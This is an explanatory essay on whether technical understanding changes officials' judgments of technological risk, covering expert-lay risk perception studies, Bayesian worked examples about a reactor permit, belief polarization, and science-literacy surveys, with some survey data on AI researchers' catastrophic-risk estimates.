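# Does technical understanding change how officials judge risks from new technology?

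## Technical understanding, risk judgments and policy instruments

Officials who regulate new technologies, such as legislators, ministers and regulatory agency staff, have to judge how dangerous a technology is, often before it has had time to do much harm. Many of them did not train in the field they regulate. A common proposal is to teach them more about it, through briefings, scientific advisers or the hiring of scientists and engineers. Supporters argue that officials who misjudge what a technology can do will rely on it too much in some areas and dismiss it in others. This concern motivated the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), a survey of what national security practitioners believe artificial intelligence (AI) can do.

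Whether more knowledge produces better judgment is disputed. Scientists and policymakers have often blamed public mistrust of a technology on ignorance of the science. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) call this explanation flawed in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. Officials differ from the public because they have staff to consult, parties to answer to and rules to write, any of which could change how they use what they learn.

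### Four kinds of understanding

People use the phrase "technical understanding" for at least four different things. One is knowing how a technology works, such as knowing that a nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so a loss of cooling water is dangerous even after shutdown. Another is numeracy, which lets a person see that doubling a one-in-a-million risk matters much less than doubling a one-in-ten risk. A third is knowing what experts conclude without being able to explain why. A fourth is access to people who know, such as a staff scientist, which an official may have even without any of this knowledge.

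Technical understanding in the strict sense means knowing how a technology works and fails, and being able to follow quantitative evidence about it. If politicians become less worried about a product after researchers tell them that nearly all specialists consider it safe, they have shown that they trust specialists, but they may understand the product no better than before. They would have little to go on if a new version appeared that no specialist had yet assessed.

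Technical understanding can also help without changing anyone's estimate of a risk. A guide to risk controversies from the US National Academies suggests that people who know the basics of risk analysis may find disputes among technical experts less arbitrary. An official with this knowledge could see what two engineers disagree about even without knowing which one is right.

### Probability, severity and acceptability

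A risk judgment covers how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, and whether it is acceptable. If a government proposes to bury nuclear waste under a rural district, geologists can estimate the chance that groundwater will reach the containers and carry radioactive material to the surface. Health physicists can estimate the dose that residents would receive and how many cancers it would cause. An official who understands these technical facts, which may be uncertain, is better placed to judge the likelihood and severity of harm.

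Technical estimates only partly determine whether a risk is acceptable. A leak that would deliver a tiny dose is easier to accept than one that would make a town uninhabitable. But the estimates do not determine whether a district should bear a risk to supply other people with electricity, or whether to trust the company running the site. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The perception gap* (2012), most radiation experts rate nuclear power and nuclear waste as less risky than the public does, and medical X-rays and radon gas as more risky. The article attributes acceptance of a risk partly to trust in the people who manage the technology and partly to its direct personal benefits. For example, an X-ray can give a patient a diagnosis, but people living near a waste site may benefit very little from it.

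Two officials can therefore agree on every number and still disagree about the permit, and neither of them need have misunderstood anything.

### Regulatory instruments

An official who decides that a risk calls for action must then choose a regulatory instrument, or legal tool. A ban forbids an activity with no planned end, as the European Union's ban on asbestos does. A moratorium forbids it temporarily, as when New York State in 2022 placed a two-year halt on issuing certain permits for cryptocurrency mining at fossil-fuel power plants. A license requires an authority's approval before anyone may act, as with new medicines in the United States. A safety standard allows the activity but sets what the product must do or contain, such as front airbags in new cars. A liability rule allows the activity but determines who pays if harm follows. European law, for example, makes producers pay for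 injuries from defective products whether or not they were careless. A disclosure duty requires only information, such as the annual reports US factories must make on the toxic chemicals they release.

Bans, safety standards and liability rules require different amounts of technical knowledge from the people who write them. A legislature can ban a substance while knowing very little about it. To write a safety standard, someone has to know which property of the product causes the harm, how to measure it and what level manufacturers can achieve. A liability rule postpones much of the technical argument until a court considers an actual injury. So there is some reason to expect that officials who learn more will choose different policy instruments, even if they remain just as worried.

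### Three hypotheses

There are three main views of what happens when officials learn more about a technology, and each predicts a different pattern in data. Suppose researchers ask the legislators of two equally large parties to rate the danger of a technology from 0 to 10. Specialists rate it 3. The researchers then brief some of the legislators, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest. The figures below are invented.

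| | Party A | Party B | Average | Gap | Favor a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No briefing | 4 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 50% |
| Convergence | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 1 | 35% |
| Polarization | 3 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 50% |
| Change of instrument | 4 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 25% |

The convergence hypothesis holds that informed people's judgments move toward the expert view, the position that most specialists hold on a factual question. In data, the average judgment shifts toward that view. Accuracy-motivated reasoning, in which people weigh evidence to reach the true answer, should produce this shift. One example of such reasoning is Bayesian updating, a rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

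Polarization is a widening gap between groups as their members learn more. The usual explanation is directional reasoning, also called motivated reasoning, in which people weigh evidence to protect an existing belief or their loyalty to a group. A well-informed partisan has more facts to choose from and may be better at finding fault with the inconvenient ones. In the table, polarization leaves the average unchanged, so a researcher who looked only at averages would conclude that the briefing had no effect.

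The third hypothesis is that technical understanding mainly changes which policy instruments officials choose. Briefed and unbriefed legislators would report the same level of concern, but the briefed ones would prefer different rules, such as licensing instead of a ban. Researchers who ask only about concern would miss this difference.

The hypotheses can also be true together. If Party A's rating fell from 4 to 1.5 and Party B's from 6 to 5, the average would fall to 3.25, close to the specialists' rating, while the gap between the parties would grow from 2 points to 3.5. A study has to report the average, the gap and the preferred rules separately to show which of the three hypotheses it supports.

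### How experts and lay people rate hazards

Experts' and other people's judgments of risk can only converge if they differ to begin with. The best-known evidence that they differ comes from the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues, and *Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) brought that work to a wide scientific readership. The researchers asked three lay groups and a group of risk experts to rate the risk of thirty activities and technologies. The lay groups were members of the League of Women Voters (a US civic organization), students, and members of a community service club. The experts considered electric power, surgery, swimming and X-rays riskier than the lay groups did, and nuclear power, police work and mountain climbing much less risky. The League members and the students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the thirty, while the experts ranked it twentieth.

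The experts' risk ratings closely followed the number of people each activity kills in a year, with a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match. For the lay groups, the correlations were between 0.50 and 0.62. Slovic's group then combined the League members' and students' own estimates of deaths with their ratings of how much they dreaded each hazard, how severe its harms were and how much worse a disastrous year would be. The combination reproduced the same people's risk ratings almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.95. Lay people apparently used "risk" to mean much more than the death toll, which counts against explaining their ratings as plain ignorance of the death rates.

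Later work with some 90 hazards showed what else they meant. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity* reports that people thought of dynamite as deadly but fairly controllable. They saw microwave ovens as poorly understood and slow to show their effects, but also as voluntary and unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Nuclear power did badly on almost every count, since respondents saw it as involuntary, uncontrollable, unknown, unfairly distributed and potentially catastrophic. A lesson in mortality statistics would correct one part of such a judgment but would not address the complaint about unfairness.

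The evidence that experts and lay people judge risks differently is weaker than its wide acceptance suggests. In *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, Rowe and Wright (2001) reviewed the nine empirical studies that had compared the two groups. They found little evidence that experts judge risks differently from the public or more accurately. The early studies had methodological weaknesses, and social and demographic factors associated with risk judgments could explain the results of the more recent ones. For example, if most of the experts in a sample are well-paid men, and well-paid men tend to rate hazards as low whatever their profession, the comparison cannot separate the effect of expertise from that of sex and income.

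In *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) found only one earlier study that had tested expert and lay judgments of the size of risks against the facts. In that study, by Slovic and two colleagues, 15 experts of varied backgrounds came closer to the true death rates than lay people did. Wright and colleagues then compared insurance underwriters with university students and found both groups quite good at ranking lethal events by likelihood. They questioned whether it is sensible to assume, as is common, that experts are better at judging the size of risks.

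This critique means that a gap cannot be assumed for every technology, but it does not rule out the gap over nuclear power. The 2002 result also has limited reach, because underwriters ranking causes of death are in a very different position from engineers assessing a reactor they helped design. For any given technology, a shift in officials' judgments toward those of specialists counts as an improvement only if there is evidence that the two groups differ and that the specialists are nearer the truth.

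### When there is an expert view

Saying that someone moved "toward the expert view" assumes that the question is factual, that it is clear who the experts are, and that most of them agree. These assumptions can fail in toxicology. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic (1992), in *Intuitive toxicology*, found large differences between toxicologists and lay people, but also among toxicologists in industry, universities and government. Toxicologists were sharply divided over whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effect on human health. If one official were briefed by an industry toxicologist and another by an academic one, each could move toward an expert's view and the two could end up further apart.

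Agreement is also weaker evidence when the people who agree have drawn on the same sources. In an extreme case, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI language models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower spread than among human experts. Developers train such models on heavily overlapping text, so the models' agreement may reflect that overlap more than independent insight.

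The safety of eating genetically modified (GM) food meets the conditions fairly well. Specialists largely agree that the GM foods regulators have approved are as safe to eat as their conventional counterparts. This claim does not cover the effects of GM crops on farmland or the ownership of seeds. An official who learns of it and stops worrying about poisoning has moved toward the expert view, even if they oppose the crops because of seed patents.

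Experts do not agree on the risk of catastrophe from AI, so officials who learn more have no consensus to move toward. In a large 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The gap indicates that a minority gave very high numbers. The survey's wording is also disputed. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist and former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he declined to take part because many of the questions presupposed the existential-risk perspective.

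In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues put the question differently and got a different picture. They asked 4,260 AI researchers to write down what worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, against 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. About 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. The two surveys are compatible, since a researcher may put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation. But an official who wanted to know what AI researchers think could get opposite impressions from them.

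More recent work has not settled the question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. The participants were 272 AI-risk specialists from 37 countries, and the study ran between September and November 2025. Assuming no new safeguards, they gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The highest average, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction.

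Those percentages are averages of widely differing estimates. After three rounds of reading each other's reasons, the specialists still disagreed sharply about the probability of the worst outcomes. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than others in their field, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. They also consider part of the disagreement impossible to resolve with data, because how much responsibility a supplier of computing power should bear depends largely on values.

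In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This view about what to do combines estimates of probability and severity with a judgment of what is acceptable, so it is not an expert view on a factual question, however large the majority becomes. Researchers can still test convergence on narrower matters, such as whether an official knows what a current AI system can and cannot do.

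### What different studies can show

The evidence on officials comes from three kinds of study. One is the randomized experiment, such as a study of elected officials' support for bans on GM food, in which chance decides who receives the information. The groups are otherwise alike on average, so a difference between them larger than chance would produce is an effect of the information. The weakness is that researchers can usually do little more, within reason, than show politicians a short text and ask some questions. Politicians' answers may also differ from their votes, because a vote could lose them their seat and a survey answer carries no such risk.

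Correlational studies can use data on officials' actual careers and votes, but the correlations they find may have several explanations. If legislators with engineering degrees were more supportive of nuclear power, their training may have reassured them, but people who already liked the technology may also have been more likely to study engineering, or these legislators may represent districts with a power plant. Statistical controls can account only for the alternatives that researchers measured.

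Historical cases show who learned what, when they learned it, and which binding decisions followed. In any one case, though, public opinion, industry pressure and recent accidents changed along with officials' knowledge, and there is no way to observe what officials would have decided without that knowledge. Cases are better at ruling out sweeping claims. For example, a legislature that studied a technology closely and still banned it would show that understanding does not always lead to leniency.

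## How technical information changes a risk estimate and a decision

Suppose two officials must decide whether to allow a new type of reactor. The design is safe unless it contains a flaw that would cause a serious accident during the reactor's life. Official A puts the chance of a serious accident at 20%, and Official B puts it at 2%. Both then read an engineering report that finds nothing wrong. How much each official should change their estimate depends on their original estimate and on how much more likely such a report is if the design is safe than if it is flawed.

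### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, is easiest to apply to odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A's 20% is therefore odds of 1 to 4, and B's 2% is odds of 1 to 49. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio here is the probability of the evidence if the design is flawed divided by its probability if the design is safe. Suppose both officials think the engineers' tests would clear 80% of safe designs and 20% of flawed ones. A reassuring report is then four times as likely if the design is safe, so the likelihood ratio is 1/4. A's odds of a flaw fall from 1:4 to 1:16, or a probability of about 5.9%. B's fall from 1:49 to 1:196, or about 0.5%.

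Counting designs gives the same answer. A would expect 200 of 1,000 designs like this one to be flawed. The tests would clear 40 of those, along with 640 of the 800 safe ones. Of the 680 designs with a clean report, 40, or 5.9%, are flawed.

The same tests would raise an alarm over 80% of flawed designs and 20% of safe ones, so an alarming report has a likelihood ratio of 4. It would raise A to even odds (50%) and B to odds of 4 to 49 (about 7.5%).

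### Measuring the gap

| | Official A | Official B | Gap in percentage points | A's probability ÷ B's | A's odds ÷ B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 20% | 2% | 18 | 10 | 12.25 |
| After a reassuring report | 5.9% | 0.5% | 5 | 11.6 | 12.25 |
| After an alarming report | 50% | 7.5% | 42 | 6.6 | 12.25 |

Measured in percentage points, the gap between the officials' estimates narrows after the reassuring report and widens after the alarming one. If the gap is measured by dividing A's probability by B's, the opposite happens. The ratio of their odds doesn't change, because both officials multiply their odds by the same number. Neither official is biased in any of these cases, so whether a researcher finds "polarization" can depend entirely on the scale.

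Experimenters have to choose between these scales. *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) compares a person who ends up at 46% when Bayes' rule gives 47% with one who ends up at 86% when it gives 87%. Both errors are one percentage point, and the first is larger as a ratio. But the second is larger when measured by the evidence needed to correct it, because moving someone from 86% to 87% takes stronger evidence than moving them from 46% to 47%. Many surveys ask for a rating, such as 0 to 10, instead of a probability. Nobody knows exactly how such ratings map onto odds, so a gap in ratings that widens after bad news is weak evidence of bias.

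The gap also depends on how many reports the officials have read. After a second alarming report, A would be at 80% and B at about 25%, a gap of 55 points. After a fourth, they would be at about 98% and 84%, a gap of about 15 points. This assumes that each report is based on new tests, since a second report on the same data would add little. An experiment that ended after one or two reports would find a widening gap, although more reports based on new tests would eventually close it.

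### Trust and the likelihood ratio

The calculation so far assumes the authors report what they find. If A thinks the manufacturer's consultants would clear any design, A will consider a clean report equally likely with or without a flaw. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and A's estimate stays at 20%.

Partial distrust weakens the report more than one might expect. Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that the authors are honest and a 50% chance that they would clear anything. A clean report then has a 90% probability if the design is safe and 60% if it is flawed, so it is only 1.5 times as likely with a safe design. A's risk estimate falls by 6 points, to about 14%, instead of by the 14 points it would fall if A fully trusted the authors. An alarming report from the same authors would still be 4 times as likely with a flawed design as with a safe one, because authors who clear everything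 would never have written it.

A reassuring report may even raise A's estimate. If A thinks the company is twice as likely to publish such a report when it has something to hide as when it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 2 and A's estimate rises to 33%. B trusts the authors, so B's estimate falls to 0.5% after reading the same report. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly to their beliefs about the company.

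Technical understanding can matter here because it lets an official judge the report by its methods, not only by who wrote it. An official who can follow the test procedure may notice that the engineers never ran the reactor at full power, so they would have missed any flaw that appears only then. That official should revise their risk estimate less than a trusting colleague who skipped the appendix. An official who distrusts the company may find that the tests would have been hard to rig, and so revise their estimate more than they otherwise would.

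### Divergence without bias

Two people can rationally change their beliefs in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence, although psychologists have often treated this as irrational. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows when this can happen. If two people agree on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, and nothing else bears on it, they must move in the same direction wherever they started. They can move in opposite directions if another factor affects the evidence other than through the hypothesis, and they hold different beliefs about that factor. In one of the paper's examples, two spectators glance at an unfinished chess game and agree that white is winning, but draw opposite conclusions about which player is stronger because they disagree about who is playing white. In the reactor case, the other factor is the report writers'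 honesty, which affects the report but not the reactor.

Divergence need not be rare. Jern and colleagues assigned the probabilities at random, 20,000 times for each arrangement, and between 5% and 12% of the trials produced divergence.

Jern and colleagues also reinterpreted an experiment on nuclear power that Plous published in 1991. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power read identical descriptions of a real breakdown that had been safely contained. The supporters became more certain that nuclear power is safe, and the opponents became more certain that it is unsafe. Plous interpreted this as biased processing. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters may expect breakdowns in any plant and judge its safety by whether they are contained, while opponents may think that a safe plant does not break down. On those assumptions, both groups changed their beliefs in the right direction.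 Jern and colleagues claim only that the data do not rule out this explanation.

Researchers can justify almost any result like this by choosing suitable background beliefs afterwards. A better test is to give people the background beliefs first, as Jern and colleagues did with 417 people recruited online. Participants saw a chart showing how common four invented diseases were, then two contradictory test results for one patient, and judged which class of disease the patient had. In the version that also asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% became more certain when Bayes' rule implied they should, against 22% in a control group for whom it implied no change. When the rule implied less certainty, 63% became less certain, against 39% of the controls. Responses shifted in the direction the rule predicts, though many individuals did not follow it. No one had a political stake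 in the diseases, so the experiment shows only that ordinary reasoning can lead people's judgments to diverge.

Distrust may have caused a message about scientific consensus to backfire among some Americans in a 2013 experiment on climate change. Researchers told some of their 325 American and 400 Australian participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Those who got this message put the level of agreement at 91% on average, compared with 57% among those who did not. The message also raised acceptance of human-caused warming among Australians, most of all among supporters of free markets, but lowered it among Americans with the strongest free-market views. Using a Bayesian model fitted to the answers, the researchers attributed the fall to active distrust, meaning that these Americans expected climate scientists to agree even if the claim was false.

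The evidence for this reversal is weak. The difference between the two countries narrowly missed statistical significance on one measure of acceptance and narrowly reached it on another. The model also assumes the distrust without explaining it. If people came to distrust climate scientists because they disliked the policies that might follow from the science, their Bayesian updating would be correct but would rely on a biased judgment of the scientists.

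The amount of polarization that can be justified under Bayes' rule is also limited because a person who follows the rule cannot expect new evidence, on average, to make them more worried or less worried. Statisticians call this the martingale property. Before opening the engineering report, A should expect a 68% chance that it will be reassuring, which would lower A's estimate to 5.9%, and a 32% chance that it will be alarming, which would raise the estimate to 50%. The average of the two estimates, weighted by those probabilities, is 0.68 × 5.9% + 0.32 × 50% = 20%, which is A's present estimate.

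Under standard Bayesian assumptions, people cannot expect new information to move their beliefs in a particular direction on average. The philosopher Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, argues that real political beliefs often violate this condition, because people who sort themselves into like-minded groups change their views in predictable ways. *Rational Polarization* applies the objection to explanations of polarization based on background beliefs, including that of Jern and colleagues, and to those based on trust. It defends people who polarize predictably as rational, but only by giving up the standard Bayesian assumptions. This suggests a rough check for officials. A legislator who knows before a briefing that it will leave them more opposed to a reactor, whatever the engineers say, is not updating by Bayes' rule.

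### Why directional reasoning is hard to detect

In directional (or motivated) reasoning, a wish or a group loyalty changes the likelihood ratio in the odds formula. Suppose A's party has campaigned against the reactor. A might search the reassuring report for weaknesses until it seems worthless, although A would have accepted an alarming report after a quick read. A's likelihood ratio is then 1, so A stays at 20%. But an official with no stake in the matter who sincerely thinks that the report's authors declare every design safe would also stay at 20%, and the two would give identical survey answers.

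Different starting beliefs cause a similar problem. Researchers often take partisans' low quality ratings for studies with unwelcome results as a sign of bias, but even B, who has no preferred conclusion, should rate the two engineering reports differently. Suppose B thinks that one report in ten is worthless, with a conclusion no better than a coin toss. B should then put the chance that a report is worthless at about 7% if it is reassuring and about 21% if it is alarming, because B was already nearly sure that the design was safe and a worthless report would explain the unexpected result.

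Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that two common experimental designs do not isolate the effect of political motivation. In one, researchers describe the same study methods to every participant but vary whether the conclusion is welcome or unwelcome. In the other, they attribute the same information either to the participant's own party or to its opponents. Researchers assign the versions at random, so the version does cause any difference in response between the groups. But changing the conclusion also changes how well the study fits what the participant already believed, and changing the party also changes how reliable the source seems.

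One way to test how people update their beliefs is to measure their prior beliefs and then give them evidence of known strength. In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin and colleagues asked 501 Americans how likely each of 16 political statements was to be true. They then showed participants the word "true" or "false" for each statement, after explaining that this signal was right two times out of three. By Bayes' rule, a participant who started at 60% and saw "true" should move to 75%. Participants also took a test of analytic thinking, with questions that have a tempting wrong answer. High scorers came closer to the Bayesian figure than low scorers, but this relationship was clear only when the researchers measured errors by subtraction, and was weak when they used ratios. There was little sign that analytic thinking made people more biased toward their own party.

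That result counts against one explanation for why the most scientifically literate partisans disagree the most in surveys such as Dan Kahan's. But a one-word signal, unlike a technical report, contains no details for a skilled partisan to dispute.

*Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) uses more realistic information. Its test relies on the fact that, under Bayes' rule, the order in which people receive information doesn't affect their final estimate. If A reads one reassuring and one alarming report, A ends up back at 20% whichever came first. But if people process arguments in a partisan way, learning their party's position first should affect how they interpret everything they read afterwards.

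In the first experiment, participants read reasons for or against real US ballot propositions and learned which party's politicians supported each one, in random order. An endorsement from their own party influenced their intended vote more than twice as much as a favorable reason did. The endorsement had no more influence when it came first, which suggests that people used it as information.

In the second experiment, participants were randomly assigned to argue for or against a proposition. When they learned their side only after reading the information, stated support was about 7% higher among those arguing in favor than among those arguing against. The difference was nearly 12% when they knew their side from the start. Little and Nunnari conclude that arguing may produce motivated reasoning more readily than partisanship does. They speculate that politicians may be especially prone to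 it, but they did not test politicians. If they are right, a briefing should do more good before an official has taken a public position than after.

The setting may also affect how much evidence changes people's minds. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* reports experiments on the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, that measured attitudes toward the law separately from factual beliefs about it. A partisan can accept a new fact about a law and still dislike the law just as much.

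### From an estimate to a vote

A simple rule for turning a risk estimate into a decision is to restrict the technology if the probability of harm multiplied by the loss exceeds the cost of the restriction. Suppose a serious accident would cost $10 billion, and a ban would remove the risk completely but cost $500 million in lost electricity. The decision threshold, the probability above which a ban is worthwhile, is $500 million divided by $10 billion, or 5%.

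After the reassuring report, A's estimate falls from 20% to 5.9%. That is still above the 5% threshold, so A still votes for the ban. B's estimate was below the threshold before the report and stays there. The gap between their estimates shrinks by more than two-thirds, but they still vote differently.

The alarming report, by contrast, widens the gap from 18 points to 42 but brings the votes together. B's estimate rises from 2% to 7.5%, which crosses the threshold, so B joins A in voting for the ban. A's estimate rises much more, by 30 points, but A would have voted for the ban anyway. Studies that measure only belief would not show whose vote changed. This is a reason to value work such as Adam Zelizer's experiment with briefings in a state legislature, which tracked support for bills.

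The threshold is partly a value judgment, because an official who counts the loss as larger will act at a lower probability. The rule ignores who bears the loss and whether the official will lose their seat over a vote, so it is better as a benchmark than as a description of what legislators do.

### More than two instruments

Officials usually have options between allowing a technology freely and banning it. Suppose they could also require a backup cooling system, at a cost of $100 million, which would prevent three-quarters of the accidents. The total expected cost of each choice is the cost of the rule plus the expected loss from the remaining accidents. The table shows these totals in millions of dollars.

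| | Estimate | Allow freely | Safety standard | Ban | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before any report | 20% | 2,000 | 600 | 500 | Ban |
| A, after reassurance | 5.9% | 588 | 247 | 500 | Safety standard |
| A, after alarm | 50% | 5,000 | 1,350 | 500 | Ban |
| B, before any report | 2% | 200 | 150 | 500 | Safety standard |
| B, after reassurance | 0.5% | 51 | 113 | 500 | Allow freely |
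| B, after alarm | 7.5% | 755 | 289 | 500 | Safety standard |

There are now two thresholds. Allowing the reactor freely is cheapest below about 1.3%, banning it is cheapest above 16%, and the safety standard is best in between. The reassuring report, which changed no votes when a ban was the only alternative, now changes both officials' preferences. A switches from the ban to the standard, and B switches from the standard to allowing the reactor freely. The alarming report, which previously changed B's vote, now changes neither preference. The same shift in belief can therefore look important or trivial depending on which options the official has in a study or a bill.

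Technical information can also change the choice without changing the risk estimate. Suppose A keeps the original estimate that the unmodified reactor has a 20% chance of a serious accident, but an engineer convinces A that the backup system would prevent 95% of accidents instead of 75%. The expected cost of the safety standard then falls from $600 million to $200 million. Since a ban costs $500 million, A would switch from the ban to the standard.

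## Science knowledge and risk perception in the general public

Most research on knowledge and risk judgment concerns the general public, because citizens are easier to survey than legislators. Much of it tests the deficit model, the view that people resist technologies such as nuclear power and genetic engineering because they know too little science. The model implies that people who know more science hold views closer to expert opinion, which surveys can test. It also implies that teaching people science moves their views closer to expert opinion, which requires teaching experiments to test.

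### A small correlation that varies by topic

*Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) pooled the raw data from 193 national surveys in 40 countries, most from 1989 to 2004. Respondents answered quiz questions, such as whether lasers work by focusing sound waves, and gave their opinions of science or of particular technologies. After adjusting for age, sex and education, the study found that people who knew more were slightly more favorable. The average coefficient was 0.08, which means that someone whose quiz score was one standard deviation above average (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average) would be expected to be 0.08 standard deviations more favorable. On a 0–10 scale with a standard deviation of 3 points, that is about a quarter of a point.

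The relationship depends on the topic and the kind of knowledge the quiz measured. The table gives the coefficients implied by Allum and colleagues' statistical model.

| Attitude toward | General science knowledge | Knowledge of biology and genetics |
|---|---|---|
| Science in general | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Genetic medicine | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Nuclear power | 0.12 | no data |
| GM food | 0.03 | 0.07 |
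| Environmental science | −0.03 | 0.12 |

The figures for genetic medicine are imprecise, and the 0.22 is not statistically distinguishable from the 0.14 for science in general. The GM food row is more informative. General science knowledge has almost no relation to views of GM food, but knowledge of biology has some. This makes sense because knowing how lasers work gives people no reason to eat or avoid a modified tomato. Several of the surveys included the false statement that ordinary tomatoes contain no genes, and someone who believes it may well find a tomato with genes alarming.

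The environmental figures are harder to explain. Allum and colleagues found it strange that biology knowledge predicted environmental attitudes so well. The slightly negative figure for general knowledge does not show that knowledgeable people cared less about the environment. One survey statement was that science will solve environmental problems with little change to our way of life, and a well-informed person could easily reject that out of concern for the environment.

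Differences between countries accounted for only about 10% of the variation in the results. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) later used a 2018 survey to extend the comparison to 144 countries, and found a positive correlation between science knowledge and attitudes to science in all but one. The correlation is small, however, and may exist partly because people who already like science learn more about it.

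### Science literacy and cultural values

A correlation near zero across a whole population can hide opposite trends in two groups. Kahan, Peters and colleagues looked for such trends in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change* (2012), using a survey of 1,540 US adults from January 2010. Respondents rated the risk of climate change and of nuclear power from 0 to 10. They also answered eight science questions, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and a set of numerical problems.

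The numerical problems ranged from very easy to very hard. 88% of respondents could pick the largest of several percentages, but only 12% could work out the price of a ball if a bat and ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball (the answer is 5 cents). 3% solved a problem about mammograms that requires the kind of counting used above for reactor designs. The test flags 9 of 10 women with tumors and 9 of 90 women without them, so a woman with a positive result has a 50% chance of having a tumor.

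Americans who scored higher on science literacy and numeracy were slightly less worried about climate change (the correlations with concern were −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for numeracy). If ignorance explained why many Americans were less worried than scientists, higher scorers should have been more worried.

Kahan and his coauthors also measured respondents' values. "Hierarchical individualists" accept social ranks and dislike government interference, while "egalitarian communitarians" want more equality and collective responsibility. Hierarchical individualists rated climate risk at 3.15 on average, and egalitarian communitarians rated it at 7.4. As literacy and numeracy rose, concern fell slightly among hierarchical individualists (a correlation of −0.12) and rose slightly among egalitarian communitarians (0.08), so the gap between the two groups was widest among the most knowledgeable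 respondents.

We can use the published coefficients to roughly calculate the ratings to expect from typical members of each group. "Low" and "high" here mean one standard deviation below and above the average on the combined test of literacy and numeracy.

| | Climate, low | Climate, high | Nuclear, low | Nuclear, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian communitarians | 8.2 | 8.4 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
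| Hierarchical individualists | 3.5 | 2.7 | 6.2 | 4.0 |

The gap between the groups is about one point wider among high scorers than among low scorers for both technologies. On climate change, this increase is small compared with the gap of nearly five points among low scorers. Values and test scores together explained 30% of the variation in climate concern. Allowing the gap to grow with test scores raised this to only 31%, an improvement that just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The survey is therefore good evidence that literacy does not close the gap, but weaker evidence that literacy widens it.

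The nuclear ratings fit two of the hypotheses. High scorers in both groups were less worried about nuclear power than low scorers, which puts their views closer to those of most radiation experts. But the difference was about twice as large among hierarchical individualists, so the gap between the two groups was wider among high scorers.

Kahan and colleagues suggest that most people gain little from being right about climate change but a lot from agreeing with their friends. One person's opinion has no effect on the climate, but an oil refinery worker who worries aloud about it may lose coworkers' goodwill. People who are good with numbers and evidence would then be better at defending their group's position. The 2012 paper presents this as a provisional explanation that needs experimental testing.

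Even if the explanation is right for citizens, legislators face different incentives. Their beliefs can change a law, so they have more reason to get the facts right. They also have more to lose by disagreeing with their group, since a party can deny them a nomination.

### Which topics show the pattern

Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, checked whether the same pattern appears on other topics. They used the 2006 and 2010 General Social Survey, a large, long-running survey of US adults, and compared respondents by general education, science courses taken and science quiz score.

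Among people with more education, liberals and conservatives differed more in their views on stem cell research, the Big Bang and human evolution. So did people from liberal and fundamentalist religious backgrounds. On climate change, the political gap was wider among people with more science education or higher quiz scores, but the religious gap was not. The climate analysis had only 141 respondents, so it adds little to the 2012 survey.

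For GM food and nanotechnology (engineering with extremely small structures), the gap between political or religious groups did not widen with education. Willingness to eat GM food had no clear relation to politics or religion at any level of education. Religious fundamentalists were more doubtful about nanotechnology than other people, but the more educated among them were no more doubtful than the less educated. Both topics had caused public controversy, so controversy alone does not produce a widening gap. Drummond and Fischhoff suggest that it depends on whether political or religious groups have publicly taken sides.

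They offer three possible reasons why the gap would be wider among educated people. Education may make people better at defending what they want to believe. It may increase their confidence faster than their knowledge. It may also help them notice which position their party or church holds. Only the first depends on reasoning skill making bias worse, and it is the one researchers have tested most directly.

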